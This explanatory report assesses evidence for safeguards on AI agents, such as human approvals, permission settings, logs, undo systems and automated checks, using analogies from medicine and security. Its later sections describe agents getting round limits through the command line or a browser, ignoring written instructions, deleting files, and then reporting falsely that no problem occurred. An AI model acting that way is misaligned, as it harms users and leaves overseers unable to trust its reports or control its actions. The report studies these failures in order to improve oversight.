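Three interviews are very few for this purpose. Even if each further interview had a 63% chance of adding a theme, three in a row would add nothing about one time in 20. Some researchers use a numerical rule instead. In an example from *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, the first interviews produce 37 themes. A later pair adds one more, or 3% of 37, which is below the chosen threshold of 5%, so the researchers stop. The rule measures how quickly new themes are appearing, but they could keep appearing slowly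 for a long time.

Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, tested saturation on 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits or the characteristics of a good leader. They defined saturation as the point where another person would be expected to add less than one new item. Reaching that point took a median of 75 people, with a range of 15 to 194 across the sets.

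Much smaller samples were enough for the most common ideas. When each person listed as much as possible, ten people produced 95% of the most salient items (those that many people mention). When researchers counted only three answers per person, the figure fell to 53%. Yet Weller and colleagues found that saturation came sooner when people gave less information. A tired group that offers a few standard answers can therefore reach saturation faster than one that thinks hard.

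Saturation is good evidence that more sessions of the same kind would bring few new ideas and that the common ideas are already on the list, but rare ideas may still be missing. An idea that one person in five would mention has about a 96% chance of coming up in 14 independent interviews, while an idea that one person in 20 would mention has only about a 51% chance.

Weller and colleagues argue that researchers usually want the most important ideas rather than all of them, and that salience is a good guide to importance. This is reasonable for a study of what people think about good leaders, but in research on safeguards, the number of people who mention a hazard is a poor guide to how much damage it could do.

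Their data also show that a total is hard to estimate from a curve that is levelling off. Their model of how new items accumulate estimated a total of 53 fruits, although the 33 people interviewed had already named 62. For one set of interviews about good leaders, the same model estimated 261 characteristics, while a capture-recapture estimate that allowed for differences in salience gave 1,165.

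### Comparing the list with incidents

A company can also check a list against information its writers didn't supply. Shebl and colleagues searched the hospital trust's database for three years of incidents involving the two antibiotics and found 22 within the scope of the teams' analysis. Thirteen (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were missed doses and two involved drug charts that gave the wrong route for the medicine.

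Neither team listed missed doses, the most common type of failure in the database. Capture-recapture couldn't have identified this gap, because its estimate of 147 failures doesn't show which ones were unlisted. Omissions may be easy to overlook when working from a map of what staff do.

With only 22 incidents to go on, the teams' lists could cover anywhere from about 39% to 77% of incidents in the long run. Incident databases also leave out whatever staff don't notice or report. A list that covers every past incident could still miss an attack nobody has tried yet, which is a serious limitation for a technology as new as AI agents.

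The invented company could collect 20 reports of agent failures at other organisations before its workshops and keep them from the participants and the facilitator. Once the list of safeguards is final, someone else would check whether any safeguard on it would have prevented or limited the harm in each report. If the company then adds safeguards to cover the failures it missed, it needs new reports for the next test, because the improved list will cover the old ones.

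### Planting gaps on purpose

Researchers can check the list against incidents, or they can leave items out on purpose to see whether people notice. The fault tree experiment used the second method, and most participants did badly.

Briand and colleagues trace the idea in software to Mills (1972), who proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing it. If testers find 40% of the artificial defects, they have presumably found about 40% of the real ones.

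The company could remove five safeguards that it already knows it needs from a draft list and ask a security tester to review the draft. Suppose the tester notices two of the five and also points out six real gaps. If the tester finds real gaps at the same 40% rate, there are an estimated 15 in total, nine of them still unknown. With only five planted gaps, this estimate is very rough. The tester's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 77%, which would put the total anywhere from 8 to 51. The company would also have to tell the tester afterwards and put the five safeguards back.

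Musa and colleagues, whom Briand and colleagues cite, argue that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, which makes testers look more thorough than they are. Using real mistakes, as in the NASA documents, reduces this problem. For an agent, the planted gaps could come from safeguards that another organisation added only after an incident.

Even a rough result lets the company estimate how often reviewers notice a gap in a list, which it needs to know to judge how much to trust their approval.

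### Working through every action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that replaces the open question "What could go wrong?" with many narrow ones. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For an approver at the invented company, the four might be:

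- **The action doesn't happen when it should.** The request never reaches the clerk, and the agent tries another route.
- **The action happens when it shouldn't.** The clerk approves a forged invoice.
- **The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The clerk approves a payment before somebody changes the bank details.
- **The action stops too soon or lasts too long.** An approval for one invoice remains valid for later ones.

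For each unsafe action, the analysts write a rule the system must follow and look for ways the rule could be broken. The approver's four questions already cover refusals and standing approvals, which workshop participants can easily forget. For a nurse giving an antibiotic, analysts find missed doses directly by asking about actions that don't happen.

Software can generate these questions automatically. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA tool that uses a language model and was tested on itself. The tool identified 13 losses and 15 hazards, listed 156 possible unsafe actions and derived a rule for each. The list had no gaps because the tool creates an entry for every combination of controller, action and type. But it covers only what is in the diagram, so if nobody draws the agent's ability to download files, the analysis leaves out downloads. The tool also marked none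 of the 156 entries as inapplicable, which may mean the model filled in every entry without judging whether the action was dangerous.

Other structured methods give mixed evidence about how much STPA might help. Teams wrote better login requirements after using STRIDE, but they still missed most of the threats on its checklists. The hospital teams also went through their process step by step, yet only 20% of the failures they found were common to their lists. A question on a form gets people to consider a hazard, but they may still answer it badly.

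The invented company could have two teams separately fill in the same STPA table, starting from the IT administrators' inventory of what the agent can reach. Both teams would be answering the same questions, so their answers would be much easier to match. If one team marked an action as safe and the other described an attack that used it, the company would know to investigate that action.

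## What became of expert recommendations in medicine and security

Medical societies have published agreed recommendations for decades, and researchers have checked how many lasted. Most of the strong recommendations remained in the next edition of the guideline. Remaining in a guideline is a weaker test than a trial, however, and when researchers tested established treatments in trials, between 13% and 40% failed, depending on the journals surveyed. A study of New York City's cybersecurity staff made a similar check on defences against hackers.

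### How many strong recommendations survived a revision

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association jointly publish guidelines on heart disease. Their strongest recommendations, called class I, say that doctors should use a treatment or procedure. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took 11 guidelines published between 1998 and 2007 and checked whether the next edition of each kept its class I recommendations. Of the 619 recommendations, the societies kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2%, and left out 10.8%.

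Recommendations based on randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, lasted best:

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Kept in the next edition | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% | 83.2% to 95.3% |
| One randomised trial, or observational data | 81.0% | 74.8% to 86.3% |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% | 65.8% to 80.5% |

After allowing for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that recommendations based on opinion had about three times the odds of being weakened or dropped as those based on several trials. The odds were just as high for recommendations based on one trial or observational data, so this limited evidence gave no clear advantage over opinion. Even among recommendations based on several trials, the societies dropped 5.7% and downgraded or reversed 3.8%, according to NEJM's *Poor Retention of Guideline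 Recommendations* (2014).

A recommendation based on opinion can stay in a guideline for years without being right, because nobody tests it. Penn Today, the news service of Neuman's university, reports that new studies seldom prompted the downgrades, and that many downgrades may have come from experts reading the existing research differently. The study shows how often two societies kept their earlier recommendations, but not how many patients benefited.

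Panels also seem to make strong recommendations more readily when they work by consensus. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) compared recommendations based on low-quality evidence. In cardiology, panels made 58% of these recommendations strong when they worked by consensus and 38% when they followed an evidence-based procedure. The gap was smaller in cancer guidelines, at 32% and 27%. Of the 115 strong consensus recommendations in cardiology, 113 favoured doing something and two were against. If workshops on AI agents have the same tendency, they will add safeguards much more readily than they remove them.

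Medical guidelines often make strong recommendations on weak evidence. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations in one set of national guidelines were based on low or very low certainty evidence, or on no studies at all. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* found that 46.0% of recommendations in 76 cardiology guidelines from 2013 to 2024 were still based on expert opinion, and 14.1% on the best grade of evidence.

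### Practices that later failed a trial

A medical reversal happens when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser one. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched for reversals in JAMA, the Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine. They found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices and set aside 1,373 that tested new ones. Of the remaining 1,644 trials, 415 had negative results. They then removed 19 cases that systematic reviews of the same practices contradicted, which left 396 reversals.

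Two other reviews used similar methods on different journals:

| Review | Where it looked | Studies of established practices | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* (2013) | One leading journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 (40%) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 (24%) |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 (13%) |

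*A decade of reversal* also counted 138 studies that reaffirmed the established practice, almost as many as reversed it.

Several of the practices that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe were safeguards in the ordinary sense:

- **Hip protectors.** These are meant to absorb the impact of a fall. In a trial with people aged 70 or over, 18 of the 276 people who were prescribed them broke a hip, compared with 20 of 285 who only received information.
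- **Compression stockings after a stroke.** National guidelines recommended them to prevent blood clots in the legs. Clots occurred in 10% of patients with thigh-length stockings and 10.5% without, and the stockings caused more adverse events (5% against 1%).
- **Gloves and gowns for every patient contact.** Ten intensive care units adopted this rule and ten carried on as usual. The trial found no significant difference in how often patients picked up two kinds of resistant bacteria.

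Some of these results are weaker than the word "reversal" suggests. The glove and gown trial's results were compatible with anything from about six fewer infections or carriers per 1,000 patient-days to about three more, so the rule may still have done some good. Not every reversal overturned an expert agreement, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline included it or if even a few doctors used it outside trials.

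Gastroenterology guidelines appear much more stable. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) examined 129 guidelines that had at least two editions between 1990 and 2019 and found only 11 reversals. It counted a reversal only when the new edition advised against a previously recommended practice without recommending a replacement. This excluded downgrades and omissions, which made up all the losses in cardiology apart from outright reversals.

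Two of the 11 cases show how separate organisations can make the same mistake. In 2010 the American College of Gastroenterology suggested considering the drug pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease. Two years later, the European Association for the Study of the Liver recommended it for severe cases with ongoing sepsis. The only trial behind the American advice was also one of three behind the European advice. Further trials found no improvement in short-term survival, and both organisations withdrew their support in 2018.

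In another case, an American endoscopy society recommended antibiotics before some procedures to prevent a heart infection, citing a guideline from the American Heart Association. The society later reversed this advice, citing a newer guideline from the same association. Anyone who counted the two organisations as independent supporters of antibiotics would have counted one opinion twice.

### Why nobody knows the true failure rate

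Researchers don't choose practices to test at random, since they have more reason to run a trial when doctors disagree. Journals may also prefer a surprising result to a reassuring one, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' choices could have affected their list.

Trials can overstate how often medical practices fail if researchers are more likely to test the ones doctors doubt. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices. They doubt 100, of which 40 don't work, and trust the other 900, of which 45 don't work. If researchers test half of the doubted practices and one in 20 of the trusted ones, they will run 95 trials and find about 22 failures. That is a failure rate of 23%, while the true rate across all 1,000 practices is 8.5%.

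The error could also go the other way. Strong agreement could keep a useless treatment from being tested, because doctors may consider it unethical to withhold something everyone believes in. An untested practice can't be counted as a success or a failure.

The invented company would face the same problem if it tested only the safeguards that people complain about. Clerks who dislike approvals might persuade it to test those, while nobody checks the logs. The company would then learn something about approvals but very little about the other safeguards on the list.

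### A surgical panel that trials confirmed

Carotid endarterectomy is an operation that clears a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent strokes. An expert panel rated how appropriate it was for different types of patient, using the RAND/UCLA method, the variant of Delphi in which experts rate, meet and rate again. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria* (Shekelle, Chassin and Park, 1998) compared these ratings with the results of later randomised trials. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 types of patient and refuted none.

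This result favors expert agreement, and the panel couldn't have fitted its answers to the trials because they came later. If the 44 confirmations were independent, they would suggest an error rate below about 7%. They weren't independent, because the paper's reference list contains only about half a dozen later trials of the operation, and one trial can confirm the ratings for many types of patient. The 44 types also covered just under 30% of the operations performed in 1981, and the trials neither confirmed nor refuted the panel's ratings for the rest.

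The panel may have had an advantage over a workshop on AI agents, because it probably had more than opinion to work from. Doctors had been comparing this surgery with other treatment since at least 1970, the date of one report that Shekelle and colleagues cite. Two of the three researchers worked at RAND, which helped develop the method. A later review, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), reached the conclusion stated in its title, and Shekelle also co-wrote it.

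### What New York's security staff proposed

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out how an attacker or an accident could harm a system and what to do about it. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) taught one version to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, the agency that defends the city's computers. The participants made up 37% of the agency's staff and had no practical experience of threat modelling.

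Everyone attended a one-hour class. The instructor used made-up examples, including the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*, to avoid steering people towards approved answers about their own systems. Each person then spent up to an hour alone with an interviewer, applying the method to their own job. They named their goal, picked the asset everything else depended on, listed how it could fail, and proposed defences.

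The sessions produced 147 proposals. The participants said that 33% were new, 31% improved on existing defences, and the agency had already adequately implemented the other 36%.

Two senior leaders then judged the plans and concluded that 24 of the 25 would address the threats identified, though they rated eight of those only "somewhat likely" to do so. They found 16 detailed enough to carry out. They also spotted and rejected a fake plan that the researchers had slipped in. But they were the agency's own leaders, had been trained in the same method, and scored the plans jointly, so their approval doesn't amount to agreement among independent outside experts.

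The agency adopted eight kinds of measure, and the researchers got results for three of them after 120 days:

| Measure | People who recommended it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A second login step for 80 accounts | 7 | Stopped attempts to hijack 5 privileged accounts |
| 1,331 new sensors on unmonitored machines | 4 | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A 24-hour trial that invited outside researchers to look for flaws | 1 | Found 3 unknown flaws in a public web server |

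The invitation to outside researchers came from a single participant, so a report that kept only repeated proposals would have dropped it.

The login result is the most convincing. Attackers normally reach a second login step only after getting the password right, and these accounts had no second step before the study, so the log gives a fair idea of what would have happened without one. The sensor result is harder to judge. The agency's lead sensor engineer said all 541 attempts could have led to successful attacks or made systems unavailable, but some might have failed anyway.

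Stevens and colleagues had no control group because they were working inside a live security operation. We can't tell whether threat modelling produced these proposals or whether an hour set aside to think about security would have worked as well. Many of the measures were standard advice that the agency hadn't yet followed, despite meeting its compliance rules. The sessions may have helped mainly by getting people to act on what the field already knew, rather than by discovering the right measures.

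The study also does not show whether the new defences were sufficient, because the researchers drew their data only from those defences and would have missed any attack that got past all of them. Two of the adopted measures resemble safeguards for AI agents, though neither has a reported result: a second person now reviews changes to access rules, and the agency audits user permissions every month.

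### Why experience didn't expose the failures

The best-supported difference between recommendations that lasted and those that didn't is whether trial evidence supported them. Direct experience was a less reliable guide than one might expect, since doctors had been using the reversed practices on patients, sometimes for decades.

A doctor can see what happened after a treatment but not what would have happened without it. On a ward where every stroke patient wears compression stockings, 90% get no clot, so the stockings seem to work. But a trial with about 2,500 patients showed that the figure was nearly the same without them.

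One person can miss even a large difference between treatments. In a trial of machines that perform chest compressions after cardiac arrest, 5.8% of patients treated with the machine survived to leave hospital, compared with 9.9% of those who received compressions by hand. A paramedic who treats 20 such patients a year would see about one survivor with the machine and two without it, and could easily attribute the difference to luck.

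The second login step in New York gave much better feedback, because results came within months and each blocked attempt could clearly be attributed to that measure. People can learn from experience when they soon find out whether they were right and can connect the outcome to what they did. If either condition is missing, years of practice may make them more confident but not more accurate.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI agents

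Some feedback on agents is fast. A developer may notice within minutes that a coding agent has changed the wrong file, so developers' agreement about common, visible mistakes deserves some trust.

Feedback on rare attacks is much worse. With 1.2 convincing forgeries a year and eight clerks sharing the work, each clerk at the invented company would see one about every seven years. A clerk who approves a forgery may hear nothing until the real supplier asks to be paid, but holding up a genuine invoice will probably bring a complaint the same week. Clerks could therefore learn from experience to approve faster without getting better at spotting forgeries.

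What people learn about agents can also go out of date. Arteries did not change in the years between the panel's review and the operations surgeons performed in 1998, but a company can replace the model behind its agent overnight, so agreement based on the old agent may not apply to the new one.

Trials of agent safeguards, however, should be easier to run than trials in medicine. A company can run the same agent on the same 1,000 invoices with and without a safeguard, planting as many forgeries as it likes, whereas a doctor can't test a patient with and without a treatment under identical conditions. Such trials work best for technical limits, because clerks who know about a trial may pay closer attention than usual. Real attackers will also change their methods once they learn what the safeguard catches. Many teams lack the means to measure results, as some of the IBM developers did.

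A company will still have to decide some things before it has any trial results. Yao and colleagues list five situations in which a strong recommendation can be right despite weak evidence, such as when the benefit is uncertain and the possible harm is catastrophic. Letting an agent change suppliers' bank details without a check could be such a case, if it saves a few minutes and one mistake could ruin the company. But only 26 of the 232 strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence in the cardiology guidelines fit any of the five situations.

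## How the commonly proposed safeguards perform in deployed agents

In 2026, developers and researchers published results for several of the safeguards that workshops keep proposing. Most concern coding agents, the most widely used kind. The results are least encouraging for human approval, because people often approve dangerous actions without recognising the danger.

### What people do with approval requests

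Users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. Users reject plans for whole tasks much more often, 39% of the time.

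To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which uses a second model to screen commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%).

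Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, so many users don't review commands at all.

People did much better in a smaller experiment, described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants went through a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went further than they should have. Thirty-four of the participants approved or refused each action themselves, and they refused about 60% of those seven. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that bad actions made up more than a third of the simulated day, while Anthropic's testers saw one among what could be dozens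 of harmless requests. The invented company's clerks, who face one convincing forgery in 10,000 invoices, are closer to the position of Anthropic's testers.

User review can fail even when users pay attention, because a request may not show what the action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or being open to such misuse. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't tell them enough to decide (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file.

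Developers who carefully review an agent's code aren't necessarily careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These percentages are high partly because they count anyone who did so for even one of the seven types. For any single type, between 21% and 36% often approved without close review.

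Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness may not cause the carelessness, but the result is discouraging for workshops that hope a frightening example will make people review more carefully.

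Field data on code review are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments became less frequent. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

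Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. Better code could also explain both the rise in approvals and the drop in comments, because reviewers probably write less when they have nothing to object to.

Reviewers can also work hard and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained defects that caused no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed such a defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot.

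Developers clearly want approvals, since 63% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues require approval or a warning before risky actions. The evidence that approvals work is weak for routine, repeated requests and better for whole plans or a short run of suspicious actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they run, because testers can't list every possible sequence of actions and reviewers of finished output miss errors. This is a good argument for checking actions before they happen, but it doesn't establish that the right check is a person clicking "approve".

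### Whether the agent asks in the first place

An approval step can rely on software that holds every payment until someone approves it, or on the agent to decide when to ask. The second kind fails if the agent doesn't ask.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, a user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder", and the proposed action either moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. The models then had to carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools.

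Every model asked less often when carrying out tasks than when judging described situations. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question to the user. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%. The tasks differed from the judgments in several ways, including that they never mentioned permission, so Pochampally can't say what caused the drop. Rewording a question without changing its meaning also changed how often one model chose to act, by as much as 52.5 percentage points. A company therefore can't learn how often its agent will ask by describing situations to the model and reading its answers.

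Explicit rules made a big difference. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models that Pochampally tested were right at least 97% of the time. Such a policy might say "ask before any payment above 1,000 euros" rather than "ask when it seems important". But these tests were short. In 28 of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, the user's instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory during a long session. A better model wouldn't fix this, because it can't follow a rule that is no longer in its memory. Software that holds the payment avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

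Asking the user before acting may also reduce overreach. Pochampally cites AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Agents that asked first exceeded it less often, but this is a correlation, and cautious agents may be more likely both to ask and to stay within their authority.

### Permissions that don't do what they appear to

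*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Three aims recurred: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement by ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. Every system addressed at least one aim, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission.

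They also tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These usually either interrupted the user often or let a model decide, with little explanation. Some settings were misleading:

- The Claude chatbot has a setting called "Needs approval". With it switched on, Claude still created an email draft without asking.
- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, gave users no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. Reopening an old session brought the access back.
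- ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings that the researchers could find. It opened Gmail freely, although ChatGPT needed permission for that elsewhere.

An email draft does little harm by itself, and the companies may have changed these products since. The review didn't measure how much damage such gaps cause, but it shows that a company can't assume a permission limit exists just because a settings page lists one. To check, the invented company would have to set the limit and then tell the agent to break it.

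Users may also choose poor limits. In the simulated day of 18 actions, one group wrote four rules in advance. Among the first 94 valid submissions, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on each action as it came up. Only 16 of the 94 people wrote rules, so the true difference could be from about 10 to 40 points. The invented company's IT administrators would probably write better rules than casual users, but they would still have to predict what the agent will try.

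Zhong and colleagues found the same difficulty in 130 of their 290 incident reports, where fixed policies were too loose or too strict. Loose policies let agents overwrite password files inside a project, and strict ones blocked legitimate work until users switched them off. One user disabled delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

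These reports are good evidence that agents need technical limits, because 56 of them describe an agent failing to follow an explicit written instruction. They can't show how often limits succeed, because nobody files a report when a blocked command does no harm. The case that permissions are effective therefore rests mostly on how they work. If the operating system blocks an agent's access to a file, the agent can't delete it unless it has another way to reach it.

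### One guarded route and one open one

Agents often have a way around a limit. In 77 of the 290 reports, a limit applied to the agent's built-in tools but not to its command line, so an agent that couldn't read a file with the reading tool could print it with a shell command.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in the code and documents of 157 open-source agent projects. In 152 of them, an agent could get similar powers by more than one route, such as a command line, a browser or a plug-in. Of those 152 projects, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation control, so checking only whether approvals exist would give a success rate of 93%.

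Checking safeguards against the particular powers agents have reveals gaps. Among projects whose agents could run commands, 30.4% had no visible isolation to contain the effects. Among projects that handled passwords or access keys, 36.1% had no visible measures for keeping these secret. In one project, anyone who could reach a certain web interface could run commands on the host computer without logging in.

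Of the 157 projects Dai and colleagues examined, 137 had ordinary software tests, but only 8 had tests with hidden instructions or similar attacks. Dai and colleagues counted what was visible in each project and didn't run the safeguards, so their figures could overstate protection where a control exists but fails, or understate it where a hosting service provides one. They also didn't measure how consistently different reviewers applied the labels.

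At the invented company, all three workshops might agree that payments need approval, and the developers might add an approval step to the payment tool. But if the agent also has a browser that is signed in to the bank, it can make payments there without approval. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the thing it protects, such as the bank account, and adding a test that fails if any route bypasses the control.

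### Who reads the logs

The gap between what people ask for and what they do is largest for logs. Logs were the most popular request in the permissions survey by Salerno and colleagues, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues log or audit their agents' actions. The two surveys reached different people, and some developers may have logs that they didn't mention. According to Wu and colleagues, the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* sometimes relied on the finished output and gave the action log little attention while the agent worked.

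People can read an agent's log and still miss the errors in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when the display listed every step with summaries in between. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors, so how a log is presented matters as well as how complete it is.

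A log's usefulness also depends on what it records. If an agent builds a program and a malicious component reads the user's access keys during the build, a command log shows only an ordinary build command. A record of which files each command opened or changed would show that the keys were read.

Some independent record is needed because agents' own accounts are unreliable. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell how an agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Where it was known when users noticed the harm, they noticed at once in 83% of cases and only later in 10%. In the other 8%, they were still unaware when a security researcher reported the problem.

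None of these studies measured how much harm logs prevent. A log can help people work out what happened and stop it happening again, but somebody has to read it before the next incident. The invented company could measure how quickly people notice a logged problem by having the agent take a harmless but forbidden action on a Friday and recording when someone first reports it.

### What can be undone

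Zhong and colleagues also recorded whether users recovered from the damage. Where this was known, 31% of cases were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were at least partly permanent. People are more likely to post about a lost drive than about a file they quickly restored, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

Ordinary undo would still not repair some of the harm in these reports. Git, which many developers rely on, restores only what someone has saved to it, and in 42% of the harmful cases the harm extended to files or secrets outside the project. Agents leaked secrets in 17% of all the cases (some of which are also in the 42%), and no backup can make a leaked secret private again.

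Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what changed and restore an earlier state. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. On 112 routine tasks, they succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

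This is the best direct evidence that undo works, though it comes from the system's own developers and from only 11 tests. Undo succeeded in eight of them, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. In the other three, the damaging changes looked like part of the task, so the agent kept them in the holding area, where the user could still reject them. But this relies on the user noticing what the agent missed, which people did badly in the approval studies. A single review at the end may get more attention than 100 requests during the task.

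File systems also can't recall a payment or an email. YoloFS requires approval before actions that can't be undone, so even a very good undo system needs a permission limit or an approval step too.

### What a weak safeguard adds to the others

A safeguard that often fails may still be worth having as one layer among several. If two safeguards fail independently, the share of dangerous actions that gets past both is:

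*share missed by both = share missed by the first × share missed by the second*

Two safeguards that each miss 30% of attacks would together miss only 9% if their misses were independent. Anthropic makes this argument for its own design, in which one check warns the agent about suspicious text in what it reads and another evaluates the agent's actions without access to that text. An attack therefore has to get past two checks that use different information.

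The experiment with 1,053 testers allows a rough test of whether the automated check and the testers fail independently. The automated check missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86.4%. If their failures had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the automated check blocked but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it missed. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have lowered the share missed from 11.0% to 10.4%.

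A person who saw only the few commands the automated check flagged might do much better than someone clicking through dozens, but the experiment didn't test this. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. In the earlier tests, its automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

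Whether a weak safeguard is worth the work depends on how bad the harm would be. Suppose an approver at the invented company catches forged invoices at the testers' rate of 13.6%, and the company receives 1.2 convincing forgeries a year. Approvals would then stop about 0.16 forgeries a year. If each forgery would cost 5,000 euros, that saves about 800 euros a year, but reviewing 12,000 invoices at a minute each takes 200 hours. If each would cost 500,000 euros, the same work would save about 80,000 euros a year. Neither a high failure rate nor the fact that a safeguard adds another layer is enough to decide whether it is needed.

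A layer of protection can also have very few attacks left to stop. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test three Claude models against 72 attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads, with ten attempts at each. With the automated check on, none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. Without it, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160. The models resisted these attacks well, but the test provides very little evidence about whether the check is needed. The attacks were also designed against an older model, so attackers who adapted to the new ones might succeed more often.

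Safeguards can also weaken each other. Zhong and colleagues describe users who disabled an isolated environment because of repeated requests to rerun failed commands outside it. A company that adds approvals to an isolated environment could lose both safeguards.

### Failures between organisations

All the safeguards so far belong to whoever runs the agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, consider what happens when agents affect one another. They distinguish three settings:

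- **One organisation governs every agent.** It can change or stop any of them, but errors can still pass from one agent to the next.
- **Several organisations share agreed rules.** An online marketplace is an example. Each organisation controls only its own agents, and their incentives may conflict.
- **Agents meet on the open internet.** No central authority exists, and an agent may not be able to establish who runs the other one.

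Some failures in the second and third settings can't be handled by any single organisation's safeguards. Suppose a supplier's agent sends a corrected invoice whenever it can't match a payment, and the invented company's agent pays each correction as if it were a new invoice. Each agent may be acting within its permissions, and each payment may be small enough to need no approval. The company's log contains only its half of the exchange. The company can stop its own agent but not the supplier's, and it needs the supplier's help to get the money back.

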